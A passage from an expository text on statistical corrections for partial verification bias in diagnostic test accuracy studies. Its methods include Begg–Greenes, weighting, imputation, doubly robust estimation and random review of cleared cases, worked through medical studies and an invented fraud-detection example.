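A study of a test for breast tumours provides more direct evidence that the Begg–Greenes method can overcorrect. El Chamieh, Vielh and Chevret (2022), in *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure*, studied 1,820 tumours from which doctors had drawn cells with a thin needle. The gold standard was histology, the examination of a piece of tissue. Many women with negative needle results had breast imaging for 18 months instead of histology, which provides some information about the outcomes of unverified cases.

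| Tumours with a negative needle result | Malignant | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| Checked by histology | 24 | 115 |
| Followed up with imaging | 1 | 471 |
| Lost to follow-up | Unknown | Unknown (160 in total) |

Among tumours with negative needle results, the malignancy rate was 17% with histology and 0.2% with follow-up. When El Chamieh and colleagues applied the Begg–Greenes correction, they treated every tumour without histology as unverified. The correction therefore assigned 109 cancers to the 632 unverified tumours with negative results, which lowered the sensitivity from 97% to 86%. If those cancers were spread evenly, about 81 would have been among the tumours that doctors followed up, but doctors found only one there. Imaging is a weaker check than histology and probably missed some cancers, but it is unlikely to have missed 80. More likely, doctors ordered histology when an examination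 or a scan looked suspicious, so the tumours they sent were not typical of those with negative needle results.

The true sensitivity in the emergency-room study was therefore probably higher than 24%, for the same reason. The data cannot show how much higher.

### Weighting the verified cases

We can get the same estimates by leaving out the unverified cases and giving the verified ones more weight. Among patients with a positive ultrasound, 50 of 80 had an angiogram, so each verified patient represents 80 ÷ 50 = 1.6 patients. Among those with a negative ultrasound, 28 of 407 had one, so each verified patient represents about 14.5. The 43 verified true positives then count as 43 × 1.6 = 68.8, and the 15 verified misses count as 15 × (407 ÷ 28) = 218.0. These are the numbers in the completed table, so the sensitivity is again 24.0%.

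This is inverse probability weighting, which statisticians had long used for surveys that sample some groups more heavily than others. Each verified case gets a weight of 1 ÷ π, where π is its chance of being verified. If the test result is the only recorded information, the estimate of π for a flagged case is (*s*₁ + *r*₁) ÷ *n*₁. Dividing *s*₁ by this estimate gives *s*₁*n*₁ ÷ (*s*₁ + *r*₁), which is the first term of the Begg–Greenes formula. The other terms match the same way.

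Weighting is especially convenient if investigators chose π themselves, because they don't have to guess why some cases were checked and others weren't. Suppose the fraud platform sent its specialists all 1,000 flagged posts and a random one in fifty of the 19,000 cleared posts. If the specialists found fraud in 14 of those 380 cleared posts, each would count as 50, for an estimated 700 misses. With 700 true positives, the estimated recall would be 50%. However, large weights make the estimate sensitive to individual cases. One more fraudulent post among the 380 would add 50 misses.

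### Using more of the record

If doctors also consider symptoms when deciding whom to check, investigators can make the correction separately for patients with and without symptoms, as long as the symptoms were recorded.

In the variation on Alonzo's example, doctors checked all 100 flagged people with symptoms and found disease in 70. They checked only 7 of the 70 flagged people without symptoms and found disease in 1. The simple correction would apply the combined rate of 71 ÷ 107 to all 170 flagged people and estimate 113 true positives. Correcting each group separately gives the right number, 70 + (1 ÷ 7 × 70) = 80.

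The number of groups grows quickly as investigators add covariates (the recorded characteristics *X*). Arifin and Yusof's tutorial uses data from 2,688 patients who had a nuclear heart scan, 471 of whom also had an angiogram. Splitting the patients by sex, age (above or below 60), and how doctors stressed the heart gives eight groups for each scan result. But only 5 verified patients had both a negative scan and coronary disease, so at least three of the eight groups with negative scans would contain no known misses.

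Investigators can avoid splitting the data so finely by fitting a logistic regression to the verified cases. The regression predicts each case's chance of disease from its test result and covariates, which can include continuous measurements such as age in years. Adding up the predictions for all flagged cases gives the estimated number of true positives, and adding them up for all cleared cases gives the estimated number of false negatives. If the covariates are all categories and the regression includes every interaction, the result is identical to the Begg–Greenes correction by group. With fewer interactions, data from one group can help estimate the chance of disease in another, but the predictions will be wrong if the assumed relationships are wrong.

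A second regression can predict each case's chance of being verified, which statisticians call a propensity score. Analysts can use these scores for weighting, but He and McDermott proposed using them to sort the cases into a few groups with similar scores and making the Begg–Greenes correction within each group. The correction then uses a single score in place of a long list of covariates.

These methods extend to tests that give a score. Investigators estimate the corrected sensitivity and false positive rate at each cutoff and plot them as an ROC curve.

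### Multiple imputation, and a dispute over an error

Multiple imputation repeatedly fills in each missing true status with a random guess. Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022) describe the steps in *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*. Investigators fit a regression to the verified cases and use it to calculate each unverified case's chance of disease. If the chance is 20%, a computer marks that case as diseased with a probability of 20%. Once every case has a status, investigators calculate sensitivity and specificity as usual. They repeat the random draws, perhaps 100 times, and average the results. The confidence interval combines the usual sampling error with the variation between completed data sets, using formulas called Rubin's rules.

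The method is popular partly because most statistical software supports it, it handles covariates easily, and any standard analysis will run on the completed data. It still depends on the regression model being correct and on the statuses being missing at random.

Harel and Zhou proposed multiple imputation for verification bias in 2006 and claimed that it was more accurate than the Begg–Greenes correction. In their results, Begg–Greenes gave a lower sensitivity and a higher specificity than imputation, even when verification was random among cases with the same test result. There was good reason to doubt this difference, because both methods use the same disease rates in that situation. Begg–Greenes multiplies the rates by the number of cases, while imputation draws random disease statuses from the rates and averages the results, so the two should give nearly the same answer.

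Other statisticians disputed the claim the following year, and Harel and Zhou replied. Then de Groot, Janssen and colleagues (2008), in *Multiple imputation to correct for partial verification bias revisited*, showed that the two methods give similar results and that a computational error had caused the reported difference.

The same group later compared the methods on patients examined for deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in a deep vein. All the patients had received the reference standard, so the researchers could delete some results according to various rules and see how well each method recovered the original accuracy. According to Alonzo's summary, the methods performed similarly when the reasons for missing results were straightforward, and the group recommended multiple imputation when the reasons were complicated or unknown.

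When the reason for verification is unknown, imputation can use more of the record than a simple Begg–Greenes correction, which helps if that reason is closely related to something in the record. It can't supply information that nobody wrote down. In the breast tumour study, El Chamieh and colleagues also tried imputation, using the woman's age, the tumour's size and position, and a radiologist's grade of the images. The estimated sensitivity was 87%, almost the same as with Begg–Greenes, so these covariates did not explain why the tumours sent for histology were so much more often malignant. The researchers did not have the results of the physical examination, which also influenced who had histology.

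The rheumatic heart disease study was a much easier case because its investigators had chosen which cleared children to review at random within age bands. In *Operational performance of the 2023 World Heart Federation screening criteria*, nurses in Uganda screened children with a handheld ultrasound device. After excluding children with other heart conditions, experts found the disease in 98 of 503 children with a positive result and in 24 of the 3,299 sampled children with a negative one. There were 10,658 negative results in total. The naive sensitivity was 80.3% and the naive specificity was 89.0%.

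A simple Begg–Greenes calculation on these counts estimates about 78 misses and a sensitivity of 56%. But the investigators sampled some age bands more heavily than others to match the ages of the children who had screened positive, so they used multiple imputation with age, sex, weight and school class as covariates. This gave a sensitivity of 60.0% and a specificity of 96.3%. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity was 46.6% to 73.5%, which is wide for a study of more than 11,000 children because only 24 of the misses were observed. This correction is still far more trustworthy than the one for the emergency-room patients, because it does not depend on an assumption about why a doctor chose one child and not another.

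### Doubly robust estimation

Imputation needs a correct model of disease, and weighting needs a correct model of verification. Doubly robust estimation combines the two models and needs only one of them to be correct. For each case, investigators calculate

ρ + *V*(*D* − ρ) ÷ π,

where ρ is the predicted chance of disease and π is the predicted chance of verification. For an unverified case, *V* is zero and the expression is just the prediction ρ. For a verified case, it adds the prediction's error, *D* − ρ, weighted by 1 ÷ π. The estimated sensitivity is the total of these values for the flagged cases divided by the total for all cases.

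The flagged people in Alonzo's example show how the weighted errors correct the estimate from a bad disease model. Suppose the model leaves out symptoms and gives everyone flagged a 66% chance of disease. It predicts 46.4 cases among the 70 people without symptoms, but there are really 10. Doctors verified 7 of the 70 and found 1 case, while the model predicts 4.6, which is about 3.6 too many. Each person had a one-in-ten chance of being verified, so this error is multiplied by 10. The correction is −36.4, and 46.4 − 36.4 = 10. Everyone with symptoms was verified, so the errors bring that group's estimate to its true count of 70, for a total of 80.

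If the disease model is right but the verification model is wrong, the prediction errors average out to zero, so weighting them incorrectly doesn't bias the estimate. If both models are wrong, the estimate can be biased. Alonzo reports that he and Pepe confirmed this pattern in 2005 and recommended the doubly robust method for practical use.

| Method | What investigators estimate | What has to be right |
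|---|---|---|
| Simple Begg–Greenes | The disease rate for each test result | Checking depends only on the test result |
| Begg–Greenes by group | The disease rate for each combination of test result and covariates | The groups include every characteristic that affected checking |
| Regression or multiple imputation | Each case's chance of disease | The disease model |
| Inverse probability weighting | Each case's chance of being verified | The verification model, unless the chances are known |
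| Doubly robust estimation | Both chances | Either model |

All five methods assume that statuses are missing at random given the information they use. Double robustness doesn't protect against a failure of that assumption, because if doctors used an unrecorded clue to decide which patients to verify, both models are missing the same variable.

### When several tests can lead to a biopsy

In the PROSTAGRAM study of prostate cancer screening, correcting for partial verification barely changed sensitivity. Men from the general population had an MRI, an ultrasound and a PSA test, and the investigators advised a biopsy if any of the three was positive. Of the 403 men with complete results, 166 had a biopsy, which found clinically significant cancer in 16.

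Day and colleagues extended the Begg–Greenes correction to this design. Three yes-or-no tests have eight possible combinations of results. For each combination, the researchers calculated the cancer rate among biopsied men and applied it to the unbiopsied men with the same results. They then rebuilt the two-by-two table for each test.

| Test | Sensitivity, naive | Sensitivity, corrected | Specificity, naive | Specificity, corrected |
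|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRI | 87.5% | 87.9% | 50.7% | 78.9% |
| Ultrasound | 56.3% | 56.3% | 49.3% | 78.0% |
| PSA | 37.5% | 36.4% | 80.7% | 91.6% |

The study design explains some of the stability. If PSA had been the only test, men with a normal PSA would not have had a biopsy, and the naive sensitivity would have been 100%. In this study, a positive scan could also lead to a biopsy. Ten of the 16 men with significant cancer had a normal PSA, and the naive estimate already includes them as misses.

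The correction's estimate of cancers that all three tests missed depends on a single biopsy. Of the 237 men without a biopsy, 220 were negative on every test. Only one man with three negative results had a biopsy, because software had found a suspicious spot on his MRI. The corrected total of 18 cancers implies that he did not have significant cancer, so the correction assigned a cancer rate of zero to the other 220. If he had had significant cancer, the correction would have assigned it to all 220, and the MRI's sensitivity would have fallen to about 7%.

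Day and colleagues say they did not expect sensitivity to change much, because the men came from the general population and had no particular sign of cancer. That is reasonable, but even a low cancer rate in a large group can add many misses to a study with 16 known cancers. If 5% of the 220 men had significant cancer, the MRI's sensitivity would be about 54%. The corrected sensitivities therefore depend almost entirely on one biopsy. Cronin and Vickers describe a similar weakness in a cervical cancer study, where one more miss would have lowered the corrected sensitivity from 100% to 70%. The increases in specificity are more secure, because most of the 220 men were surely free of significant cancer.

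Day and colleagues also tried two forms of multiple imputation. An ordinary logistic regression estimated 19 cancers and an MRI sensitivity of 82.2%. A version designed for data with few positive cases estimated 16 cancers and a sensitivity of 87.5%. They prefer imputation because Begg–Greenes becomes laborious with several tests. They also say that a random sample of people whose results were all negative should have the gold standard too.

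### Resampling the verified cases

Weighting produces an estimate but not a complete data set, so investigators may need a special formula for each statistic. In *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling*, Arifin and Yusof (2025) address this by drawing new data sets from the verified cases. A case with a weight of 14.5 is about nine times as likely to be drawn as one with a weight of 1.6, so the new data sets have roughly the right mix of flagged and cleared cases. Investigators then calculate ordinary sensitivity and specificity in each and average the results.

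An earlier version of the method drew only as many cases as had been verified, while the new one draws as many as were in the whole study. A second new version also draws equal numbers of diseased and healthy cases, to estimate sensitivity more precisely when disease is rare. This changes the disease rate, so predictive values calculated directly from the data sets it produces are wrong.

Arifin and Yusof tested the methods on simulated studies in which 80% of flagged cases and 40% of cleared cases were verified. With 1,000 patients, a disease rate of 40%, a true sensitivity of 30% and a true specificity of 60%, the naive estimate of sensitivity averaged 46.5%. The estimates from Begg–Greenes, weighting, multiple imputation and the new methods all averaged between 30% and 31%. Begg–Greenes and weighting matched to three decimal places in every scenario, as expected, because they are algebraically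 equivalent.

The new methods had smaller standard errors than the earlier resampling method but generally larger ones than Begg–Greenes, so their advantage over Begg–Greenes is convenience. In the scenario just described, the standard error for sensitivity was 0.028 with Begg–Greenes and about 0.035 with the new methods.

Multiple imputation did worst when disease was rare and the study was small. With 200 patients, a disease rate of 10%, and a true sensitivity and specificity of 90%, it gave an average sensitivity of 77.7%, compared with 83.0% for Begg–Greenes. Part of the error comes from the simulation, because even the analysis with every case verified averaged only 87.4%. Arifin and Yusof discarded any simulated study with an empty cell in its two-by-two table, which removed studies with no misses and so lowered the average sensitivity of the rest. That doesn't explain why imputation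 did worse than Begg–Greenes on the same data, and they call for more research on it.

They also applied the methods to two real data sets. For a liver scan, where 344 of 650 patients had been verified, correction lowered the estimated sensitivity from 89.5% to about 84%. For diaphanography, a breast examination that shines light through the tissue, only 88 of 900 patients had a biopsy, and correction lowered the estimate from 78.8% to about 29%. The 95% confidence interval for the corrected diaphanography estimate was 13% to 45% with Begg–Greenes and 18% to 55% with the new resampling methods. Each resampled data set contained 900 patients, all copied from the 88 who had a biopsy.

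## When few or no cleared cases are checked

The corrections for partial verification all need some verified cleared cases. If nobody has checked any, the sensitivity could be almost anything.

On the invented fraud platform, specialists confirmed fraud in 700 of the 1,000 flagged posts and read none of the 19,000 cleared ones. If *M* of the cleared posts are fraudulent, then

sensitivity = 700 ÷ (700 + *M*).

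*M* can be any whole number from 0 to 19,000, so the sensitivity can be anything from 100% down to 3.6%. The platform's data fit all of these values equally well, because the probability of seeing those data depends on how often the model flags a post and how often a flagged post turns out to be fraudulent, and *M* affects neither. Likewise, a Bayesian analyst who starts with a probability distribution for the fraud rate among cleared posts will finish with the same distribution if nothing in her model ties that rate to the flagged posts.

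*Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* calls this situation "extreme verification bias" and gives a hypothetical example. Doctors give 82 patients both a CT scan and an MRI scan to look for lung cancer, and do a biopsy if either is positive. The 21 patients who are negative on both scans don't get a biopsy. Nobody knows how many of the 82 have cancer, so nobody can calculate the true or false positive rate of either scan.

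Specificity is less of a problem if the condition is rare. The platform's specificity is (19,000 − *M*) ÷ (19,300 − *M*), which is at least 98% unless more than 4,300 of the cleared posts are fraudulent. If the platform is confident that there are fewer, it knows its specificity to within half a percentage point, but its sensitivity could still be anywhere from 14% to 100%.

An outside estimate of how common fraud is would also determine the sensitivity. If 5% of all posts are fraudulent, there are 1,000 fraudulent posts and the model catches 70% of them. But the result depends heavily on the estimate, since 4% would give a sensitivity of 88% and 7% would give 50%. To get that estimate, someone would also have had to check posts like the ones the model clears.

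Checking a few cleared cases does not narrow the range much unless we assume they resemble the unchecked ones. Alonzo describes a method by Kosinski and Barnhart for plotting the "test ignorance region", which is every combination of sensitivity and specificity compatible with the data. In the emergency-room study of the heart ultrasound, 28 of the 407 patients with a negative result had an angiogram. Without any assumption about the patients who had no angiogram, sensitivity could still be anywhere from 10% to 83%.

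### Comparing two tests

Even if the platform can't measure the sensitivity of its model, it can find out whether a second model is more sensitive. A method published in 1987 does this by running both tests on the same cases and verifying every case that either test flags. The total number of truly positive cases is unknown, but it is the same for both tests, so it cancels out of the ratio of their sensitivities:

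sensitivity of B ÷ sensitivity of A = true positives found by B ÷ true positives found by A.

The ratio of the false positive rates works the same way. Suppose the platform runs a new model, B, alongside its existing model, A, and specialists review every post that either flags.

| Specialists' verdict | Flagged by both | Only by A | Only by B | By neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 600 | 100 | 240 | Unknown |
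| Legitimate | 200 | 100 | 360 | Unknown |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 600 | 18,400 |

Model A found 700 fraudulent posts and model B found 840, so B is 1.2 times as sensitive. It also flagged 560 legitimate posts compared with A's 300, so its false positive rate is about 1.9 times as high. Chance is very unlikely to explain the difference in sensitivity. If the models were equally sensitive, the 340 fraudulent posts that only one of them flagged should split about evenly, and they split 240 to 100. (McNemar's test is the formal version of this comparison.)

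The platform can't work out from the ratio how large the improvement is in percentage points. If both models missed another 60 fraudulent posts, their sensitivities are 70% and 84%. If both missed another 1,860, they are 25% and 30%. This difference matters to a team deciding whether either model is good enough, though it might not matter to a team that only has to choose between them.

Adding the second model lowers the upper limit on A's sensitivity from 100% to 74%, because the specialists found 940 fraudulent posts in total and A caught 700 of them. B's sensitivity can't be higher than 89%.

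The platform also has to decide whether catching the extra fraud is worth the extra work. Chock, Irwig and colleagues (1997), in *Comparing dichotomous screening tests when individuals negative on both tests are not verified*, propose dividing the extra false positives by the extra true positives. Here that is 260 ÷ 140, so switching to B adds about 1.9 wasted specialist reviews for each additional fraudulent post it catches. Chock and colleagues caution that this ratio applies only to the population in the study. On a platform where fraud was half as common, B would catch half as many extra fraudulent posts but produce about the same number of extra false positives, so the ratio would roughly double.

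*Screening for Cervical Cancer Precursors With p16/Ki-67 Dual-Stained Cytology* used this design to compare a new way of staining cervical cells with the conventional Pap smear and with a test for human papillomavirus (HPV), the virus that causes most cervical cancers. The reference standard was available only for women with at least one positive result. The researchers calculated ratios of true and false positive rates but reported most results as ordinary sensitivities and specificities, reasoning that a woman who was negative on all three tests had almost no chance of disease.

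That assumption is more plausible with three tests than with one, but the reported sensitivities depend on it. The investigators planned for more than 25,500 women and expected 0.8% of them, about 200, to have the precancerous changes they were looking for. If 20,000 women were negative on all three tests and one in a thousand of them had the disease, the tests would have missed 20 more cases, and every test's sensitivity would be about a tenth lower than reported. The ratios between the tests' sensitivities would not change.

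Studies of this kind have to be large because their statistical power depends on the number of true positives. *Sample size calculations for comparative studies of medical tests for detecting presence* derives formulas for the sample size they need. In the cervical study, the investigators wanted a 90% chance of detecting an increase in sensitivity from 60% to 80%. They expected three-quarters of the women to complete follow-up, which would leave about 150 with disease.

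The simple ratio also requires people to take both tests. Knowing the result of one test may make someone more or less willing to have the other, which biases the comparison. *Comparing the sensitivities of two screening tests in nonblinded randomized paired screen‐positive* offers an alternative for trials that randomly assign which test comes first. Among diseased people who had B first and tested positive, investigators calculate the share that A also detects. They do the reverse for people who had A first, then divide the first share by the second. If A detects 80% of the cases that B found, and B detects 60% of the cases that A found, then A is 80 ÷ 60 = 1.33 times as sensitive as B. This works if a diseased person's chance of being positive on both tests doesn't depend on which came first, and if each test is as sensitive in the people who had it first as in everyone else.

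If we assume that A and B make their mistakes independently, we can also estimate how many fraudulent posts both models missed. Model A flagged 600 of the 840 fraudulent posts that B found, or 71%, so it should also have caught 71% of the fraud that B missed. It caught 100 such posts, so B should have missed 140 in total, 40 of which A missed too. This is the capture–recapture method, which ecologists use to estimate animal populations from repeated trapping.

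The independence assumption is doubtful because two models trained on similar examples will probably miss the same unusual frauds. If they do, 40 is too low. There could be thousands of posts using a scheme that neither model recognises, and the table would be the same. In *On the estimation of disease prevalence by latent class models for screening*, Chu, Zhou and colleagues use latent class models, which treat true disease status as a hidden variable, for studies that verify only people with at least one positive result. One of the models they consider assumes that the two tests are independent once disease status is known. An analyst can get an absolute disease rate from such a model, but the information about people who were negative on both tests has to come from the model's assumptions.

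### When a few misses decide the result

When only a few cleared cases are verified, the corrections produce an answer, but one or two patients can change it greatly. Cronin and Vickers show this with an invented imaging study of 500 people. Of the 100 with abnormal images, 75 have a biopsy and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with normal images, 40 have a biopsy and 5 of those have cancer. The naive sensitivity is 91%, and the Begg–Greenes correction lowers it to 57%.

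They then vary the number of cancers found among the 40.

| Misses among the 40 biopsied | Estimated misses among all 400 | Corrected sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 57% |
| 4 | 40 | 63% |
| 3 | 30 | 69% |
| 2 | 20 | 77% |
| 1 | 10 | 87% |
| 0 | 0 | 100% |

Each miss stands for 10 people, so moving one patient from one cell to another changes the result by up to 13 percentage points. Chance alone could easily produce differences of this size. The 95% confidence interval for 5 cancers in 40 biopsies is 4% to 27%, which corresponds to a sensitivity of about 38% to 80%.

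Cronin and Vickers simulated screening studies of 5,000 people to see how this affects tests that give a score. They set disease prevalence to 10% and the true AUC to 0.750. The chance of being verified depended only on the test score and rose with it, so the missing-at-random assumption was true by construction. When they verified about 10% of the people, the chance ranged from 0.6% in the lowest tenth of scores to 34% in the highest.

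They first selected people for verification five times from one simulated population. The corrected AUCs were 0.690, 0.852, 0.550, 0.812 and 0.790, so the same test on the same people could look barely better than chance or quite good, depending on who happened to be verified. Verification found between 0 and 4 diseased people in the lower half of scores, where there were actually 99.

They then ran the simulation 2,000 times for each of several verification rates.

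| People verified | Middle 95% of corrected AUCs | Share of 95% confidence intervals containing the true AUC |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.728 to 0.774 | 95% |
| 60%, mostly high scores | 0.713 to 0.786 | 93% |
| 30%, mostly high scores | 0.677 to 0.813 | 89% |
| 10%, mostly high scores | 0.577 to 0.860 | 77% |
| 10%, spread more evenly | 0.677 to 0.820 | 93% |
| 60%, almost none with low scores | 0.552 to 0.819 | 67% |

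The correction had little bias in the 10% simulation, where the corrected estimates averaged 0.758. But estimates from individual studies varied so much that Cronin and Vickers compare their precision to that of a fully verified study with only 100 people. The bootstrap confidence intervals were also too narrow, missing the true value almost one time in four instead of the intended one time in 20.

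The last two rows are the most useful for anyone planning a study. Verifying 60% of people gave the worst results when almost none of those verified had low scores, while verifying 10% worked fairly well when the checks were spread more evenly. A high overall verification rate therefore doesn't protect a study if investigators rarely check the cases where they would find misses.

Bootstrapping fails here because it can only reuse the cases that investigators verified. If a study found no misses, no bootstrap sample will contain one, so the estimated sensitivity will always be 100%. If it found one miss with a test score of 0.5, every miss in every bootstrap sample will have a score of 0.5, although the undetected misses surely had a range of scores.

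Cronin and Vickers found the same fragility in published studies. One cervical cancer study tested whether women could collect their own vaginal swabs for HPV testing. Of its 435 participants, 122 had a colposcopy, an examination of the cervix through a magnifying instrument, and no woman with a negative swab was found to have disease. The corrected sensitivity was 100%, but a single missed case would have cut it to 70%. The study gave no confidence interval and concluded that the test had excellent sensitivity.

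Another study corrected its estimate of PSA's accuracy for verification bias and reported an AUC of 0.86 for men under 60. It had apparently found no cancer in any of these men with a PSA below 0.9 ng/ml. Cronin and Vickers estimate that about 2,300 men were in that group and that finding one cancer among them would have lowered the AUC to 0.78. They add that the Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial suggests well over 100 of them had cancer.

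They also describe a study with a much more stable estimate. It evaluated a nuclear heart scan in 14,273 patients and reported a corrected sensitivity of 65%. Doctors had verified only 97 of the 6,745 patients with a negative scan (1.4%), but 32 of those 97 had disease that the scan had missed. With 25 misses, the corrected sensitivity would have been 68%, and with 40 it would have been 62%. The estimate was stable despite the tiny share of negative results checked because it was based on 32 misses.

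The 65% sensitivity estimate is stable but probably too low, because the correction assumes that a third of all the patients with a negative scan had coronary disease. As in the emergency-room study, doctors had probably picked out the patients who worried them for checking.

### Reviewing a random sample of cleared cases

Checking a random sample of cleared cases solves the selection problem, and Cronin and Vickers suggest planning the sample in advance if the gold standard isn't too invasive.

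*Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (Tang, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026) describes how to validate algorithms that search electronic health records (EHRs) for patients with a particular condition. The gold standard is a clinician's reading of the patient's chart. The algorithm usually flags few patients and clears many, so the investigators review every flagged chart and a simple random sample of the cleared ones.

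Let *a* be the number of true positives among the flagged charts, *N*₋ the number of cleared charts, *m* the number of cleared charts in the sample and *c* the number of misses found in it. Each sampled chart stands for *N*₋ ÷ *m* charts, so

estimated misses = *c* × *N*₋ ÷ *m*

estimated sensitivity = *a* ÷ (*a* + estimated misses).

This gives the same number as the Begg–Greenes correction, but because the investigators drew the sample themselves, they can also calculate the uncertainty from the design. If *p* = *c* ÷ *m* is the miss rate in the sample, the standard error of the estimated number of misses is

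*N*₋ × √[(1 − *m*/*N*₋) × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ (*m* − 1)].

The factor 1 − *m*/*N*₋ shrinks the error as the sample approaches the whole group, and it reaches zero when reviewers have read every chart. Tang and colleagues calculate the confidence interval for sensitivity from the logarithm of its odds, which keeps the interval between 0% and 100%. On that scale, the standard error of sensitivity is the standard error of the estimated number of misses divided by that estimate. When misses are rare and the sample is a small part of the group, this ratio is close to 1 ÷ √*c*. Precision therefore depends mainly on *c*, the number of misses the reviewers find, which explains why Cronin and Vickers got such erratic results from studies that found only a few.

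To choose *m*, investigators need a rough estimate of the miss rate. Tang and colleagues take it from the algorithm, which gives each patient a probability of having the condition. Adding up those probabilities over the cleared charts gives the expected number of misses, and over the flagged charts, the expected number of true positives. The investigators put these numbers into the formulas for a range of sample sizes and choose the smallest size that gives a narrow enough interval. If the probabilities are badly wrong, the interval will be wider or narrower than planned, but the final estimate will still come from charts that people have read.

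The same formulas show how many cleared posts the fraud platform would have to sample if its true recall were 50%, with 700 frauds caught and 700 missed.

| Cleared posts reviewed | Misses expected in the sample | Expected 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 380 | 14 | 38% to 62% |
| 1,000 | 37 | 42% to 58% |
| 2,200 | 81 | 45% to 55% |

Narrowing the interval from 24 points to 10 takes almost six times as much reading.

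If reviewers find no misses at all, the standard error formula gives zero, which would mean perfect certainty. Tang and colleagues replace it with an exact limit. They look for the largest number of misses, *K*, that would still leave at least a 2.5% chance of drawing a sample with none:

C(*N*₋ − *K*, *m*) ÷ C(*N*₋, *m*) ≥ 0.025,

where C(*n*, *m*) is the number of ways to choose *m* items from *n*. In the invented imaging study, if the 40 biopsied people had been a random sample of the 400 with normal images, finding no cancers would have been compatible with as many as 33 misses. The sensitivity could then have been as low as 67%, despite the estimate of 100%.

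Tang and colleagues tested the method on simulated groups of 3,000 patients in 162 scenarios, varying the disease rate, the algorithm's accuracy and the number of charts reviewed. On average, the naive estimate of sensitivity was 13 percentage points too high and the naive estimate of specificity was 38 points too low. With random sampling and scaling up, the average error in sensitivity fell to half a point, and 96% of the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value. The intervals for sensitivity still averaged 23 points wide with 150 to 400 cleared charts reviewed.

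They also tried directing the reviews to where misses were likely. Reviewers first read a small random pilot sample, which the investigators use to estimate the miss rate in five bands of predicted risk. If the expected gain is large enough, the investigators take more of the remaining sample from bands that are large or have a more uncertain mix of misses and true negatives. Even when misses were strongly concentrated in the high-risk bands, the intervals were only about 4% narrower.

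The real-data test used RECUR, an algorithm that searches diagnosis codes, procedures and drug records for signs that a patient's breast cancer has returned. Reviewers at Duke University read the charts of all 3,336 patients, so the investigators could see how close a sample would have come to the right answer. They looked at recurrence within three, four and five years, and excluded patients whose records did not go far enough to tell. For each period they drew 500 random samples of cleared charts, using their planning method to set the sample size.

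| Recurrence within | Patients | Cleared charts sampled | True sensitivity | Middle 95% of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 2,503 | 125 | 63.0% | 45.2% to 87.2% |
| 4 years | 2,051 | 150 | 64.7% | 49.1% to 93.6% |
| 5 years | 1,649 | 175 | 67.9% | 55.6% to 85.1% |

The average estimates were within about 3 points of the true value, and at least 97% of the confidence intervals contained it. But a team that drew only one sample for the three-year period could have estimated that RECUR finds anywhere from fewer than half of recurrences to almost nine in ten. The published percentages imply that RECUR missed 40 of the 108 recurrences in that period, and that those 40 were among about 2,370 cleared charts. A sample of 125 cleared charts would contain about two of the 40 on average, and roughly one sample in nine would contain none. By the same formulas, estimating sensitivity to within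 10 points would require reviewing about 800 cleared charts, a third of the total.

Using predicted risk to choose which cases to review did not reliably help here either. Tang and colleagues calculate that the variance under simple random sampling was only 8% to 24% higher than it would have been under a perfect allocation, made with full knowledge of where the misses were.

The method depends on reviewers reading the charts that the random draw selected. In further simulations, Tang and colleagues gave patients with the disease 1.2 times the odds of being reviewed as others in the same risk band. The sample then contained too many misses, so the estimated sensitivity was too low and fewer confidence intervals contained the true value.

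## When checking depends on unrecorded reasons or on unequal reference standards

If investigators choose at random which cleared cases to check, they know why each one was checked. In ordinary practice, a doctor decides which cases to check, often for a reason that nobody records. The missing-at-random assumption then fails, and the Begg–Greenes correction assigns the wrong disease rate to the unverified cases.

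In Alonzo's example of 1,000 imaginary people, the test flags 80 of the 100 who have the disease and 90 of the 900 who don't, and doctors verify everyone it flags. Suppose 50 of the 830 people it clears have a pain that worries their doctors. The doctors verify all 50 and one in 12 of the other 780, but nobody records the pain.

| Cleared people | Diseased | Not diseased | Diseased and verified | Not diseased and verified |
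|---|---|---|---|---|
| With pain | 8 | 42 | 8 | 42 |
| Without pain | 12 | 768 | 1 | 64 |
| Total | 20 | 810 | 9 | 106 |

The Begg–Greenes correction takes the disease rate among the 115 verified people, 9 of whom had the disease, and applies it to all 830. This gives an estimate of 65 misses instead of the true 20, and a sensitivity of 55%. The true sensitivity is 80% and the naive estimate is 90%, so the corrected estimate is further from the truth than the naive one. The correction does improve the specificity estimate, from 54% to 89.5%, close to the true value of 90%. If the doctors had recorded the pain, correcting each group separately would have given 8 + 12 = 20 misses and the right sensitivity.

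Doctors can also selectively verify the sicker patients among flagged cases. The correction then overestimates the number of true positives, which raises the sensitivity estimate instead of lowering it. The effect among cleared cases will usually be larger, because a positive result is already a reason to order an angiogram, while a doctor who orders one after a negative result must have some other reason. So when doctors act on unrecorded clues, a Begg–Greenes sensitivity estimate is more often too low than too high. It could be too high if the sickest patients with negative results go unchecked, perhaps because they are too frail for the procedure.

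### What the counts allow

A study of the 2,688 nuclear heart scans in Arifin and Yusof's tutorial shows how much estimated accuracy can depend on assumptions about the unverified patients. The scans were SPECT (single-photon emission computed tomography), which uses a radioactive tracer to show which parts of the heart muscle are short of blood. A patient counted as diseased if angiography found an artery more than 50% narrowed.

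| True status (angiography) | Abnormal scan | Normal scan |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased | 195 | 5 |
| Not diseased | 232 | 39 |
| Unknown, no angiography | 996 | 1,221 |
| Total | 1,423 | 1,265 |

Doctors verified 30% of the patients with an abnormal scan and 3.5% of those with a normal one. The naive sensitivity is 195 ÷ 200, or 97.5%, and the naive specificity is 14.4%. The Begg–Greenes correction changes these to 81.9% and 59.2%.

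Kosinski and Barnhart's test ignorance region needs no assumption about who gets verified. Statisticians more often test a correction by fitting a model and then varying its parameters a little. In *A global sensitivity analysis of performance of a medical diagnostic test* (2003), Kosinski and Barnhart point out that this explores only the neighbourhood of the fitted model. To calculate the region for the heart scan, let *a* be the number of diseased people among the 996 unverified patients with an abnormal scan, and *b* the number among the 1,221 with a normal one. Then

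sensitivity = (195 + *a*) ÷ (200 + *a* + *b*)

specificity = (1,260 − *b*) ÷ (2,488 − *a* − *b*).

Trying every possible *a* and *b* gives the whole region. Its corners are the four extreme cases:

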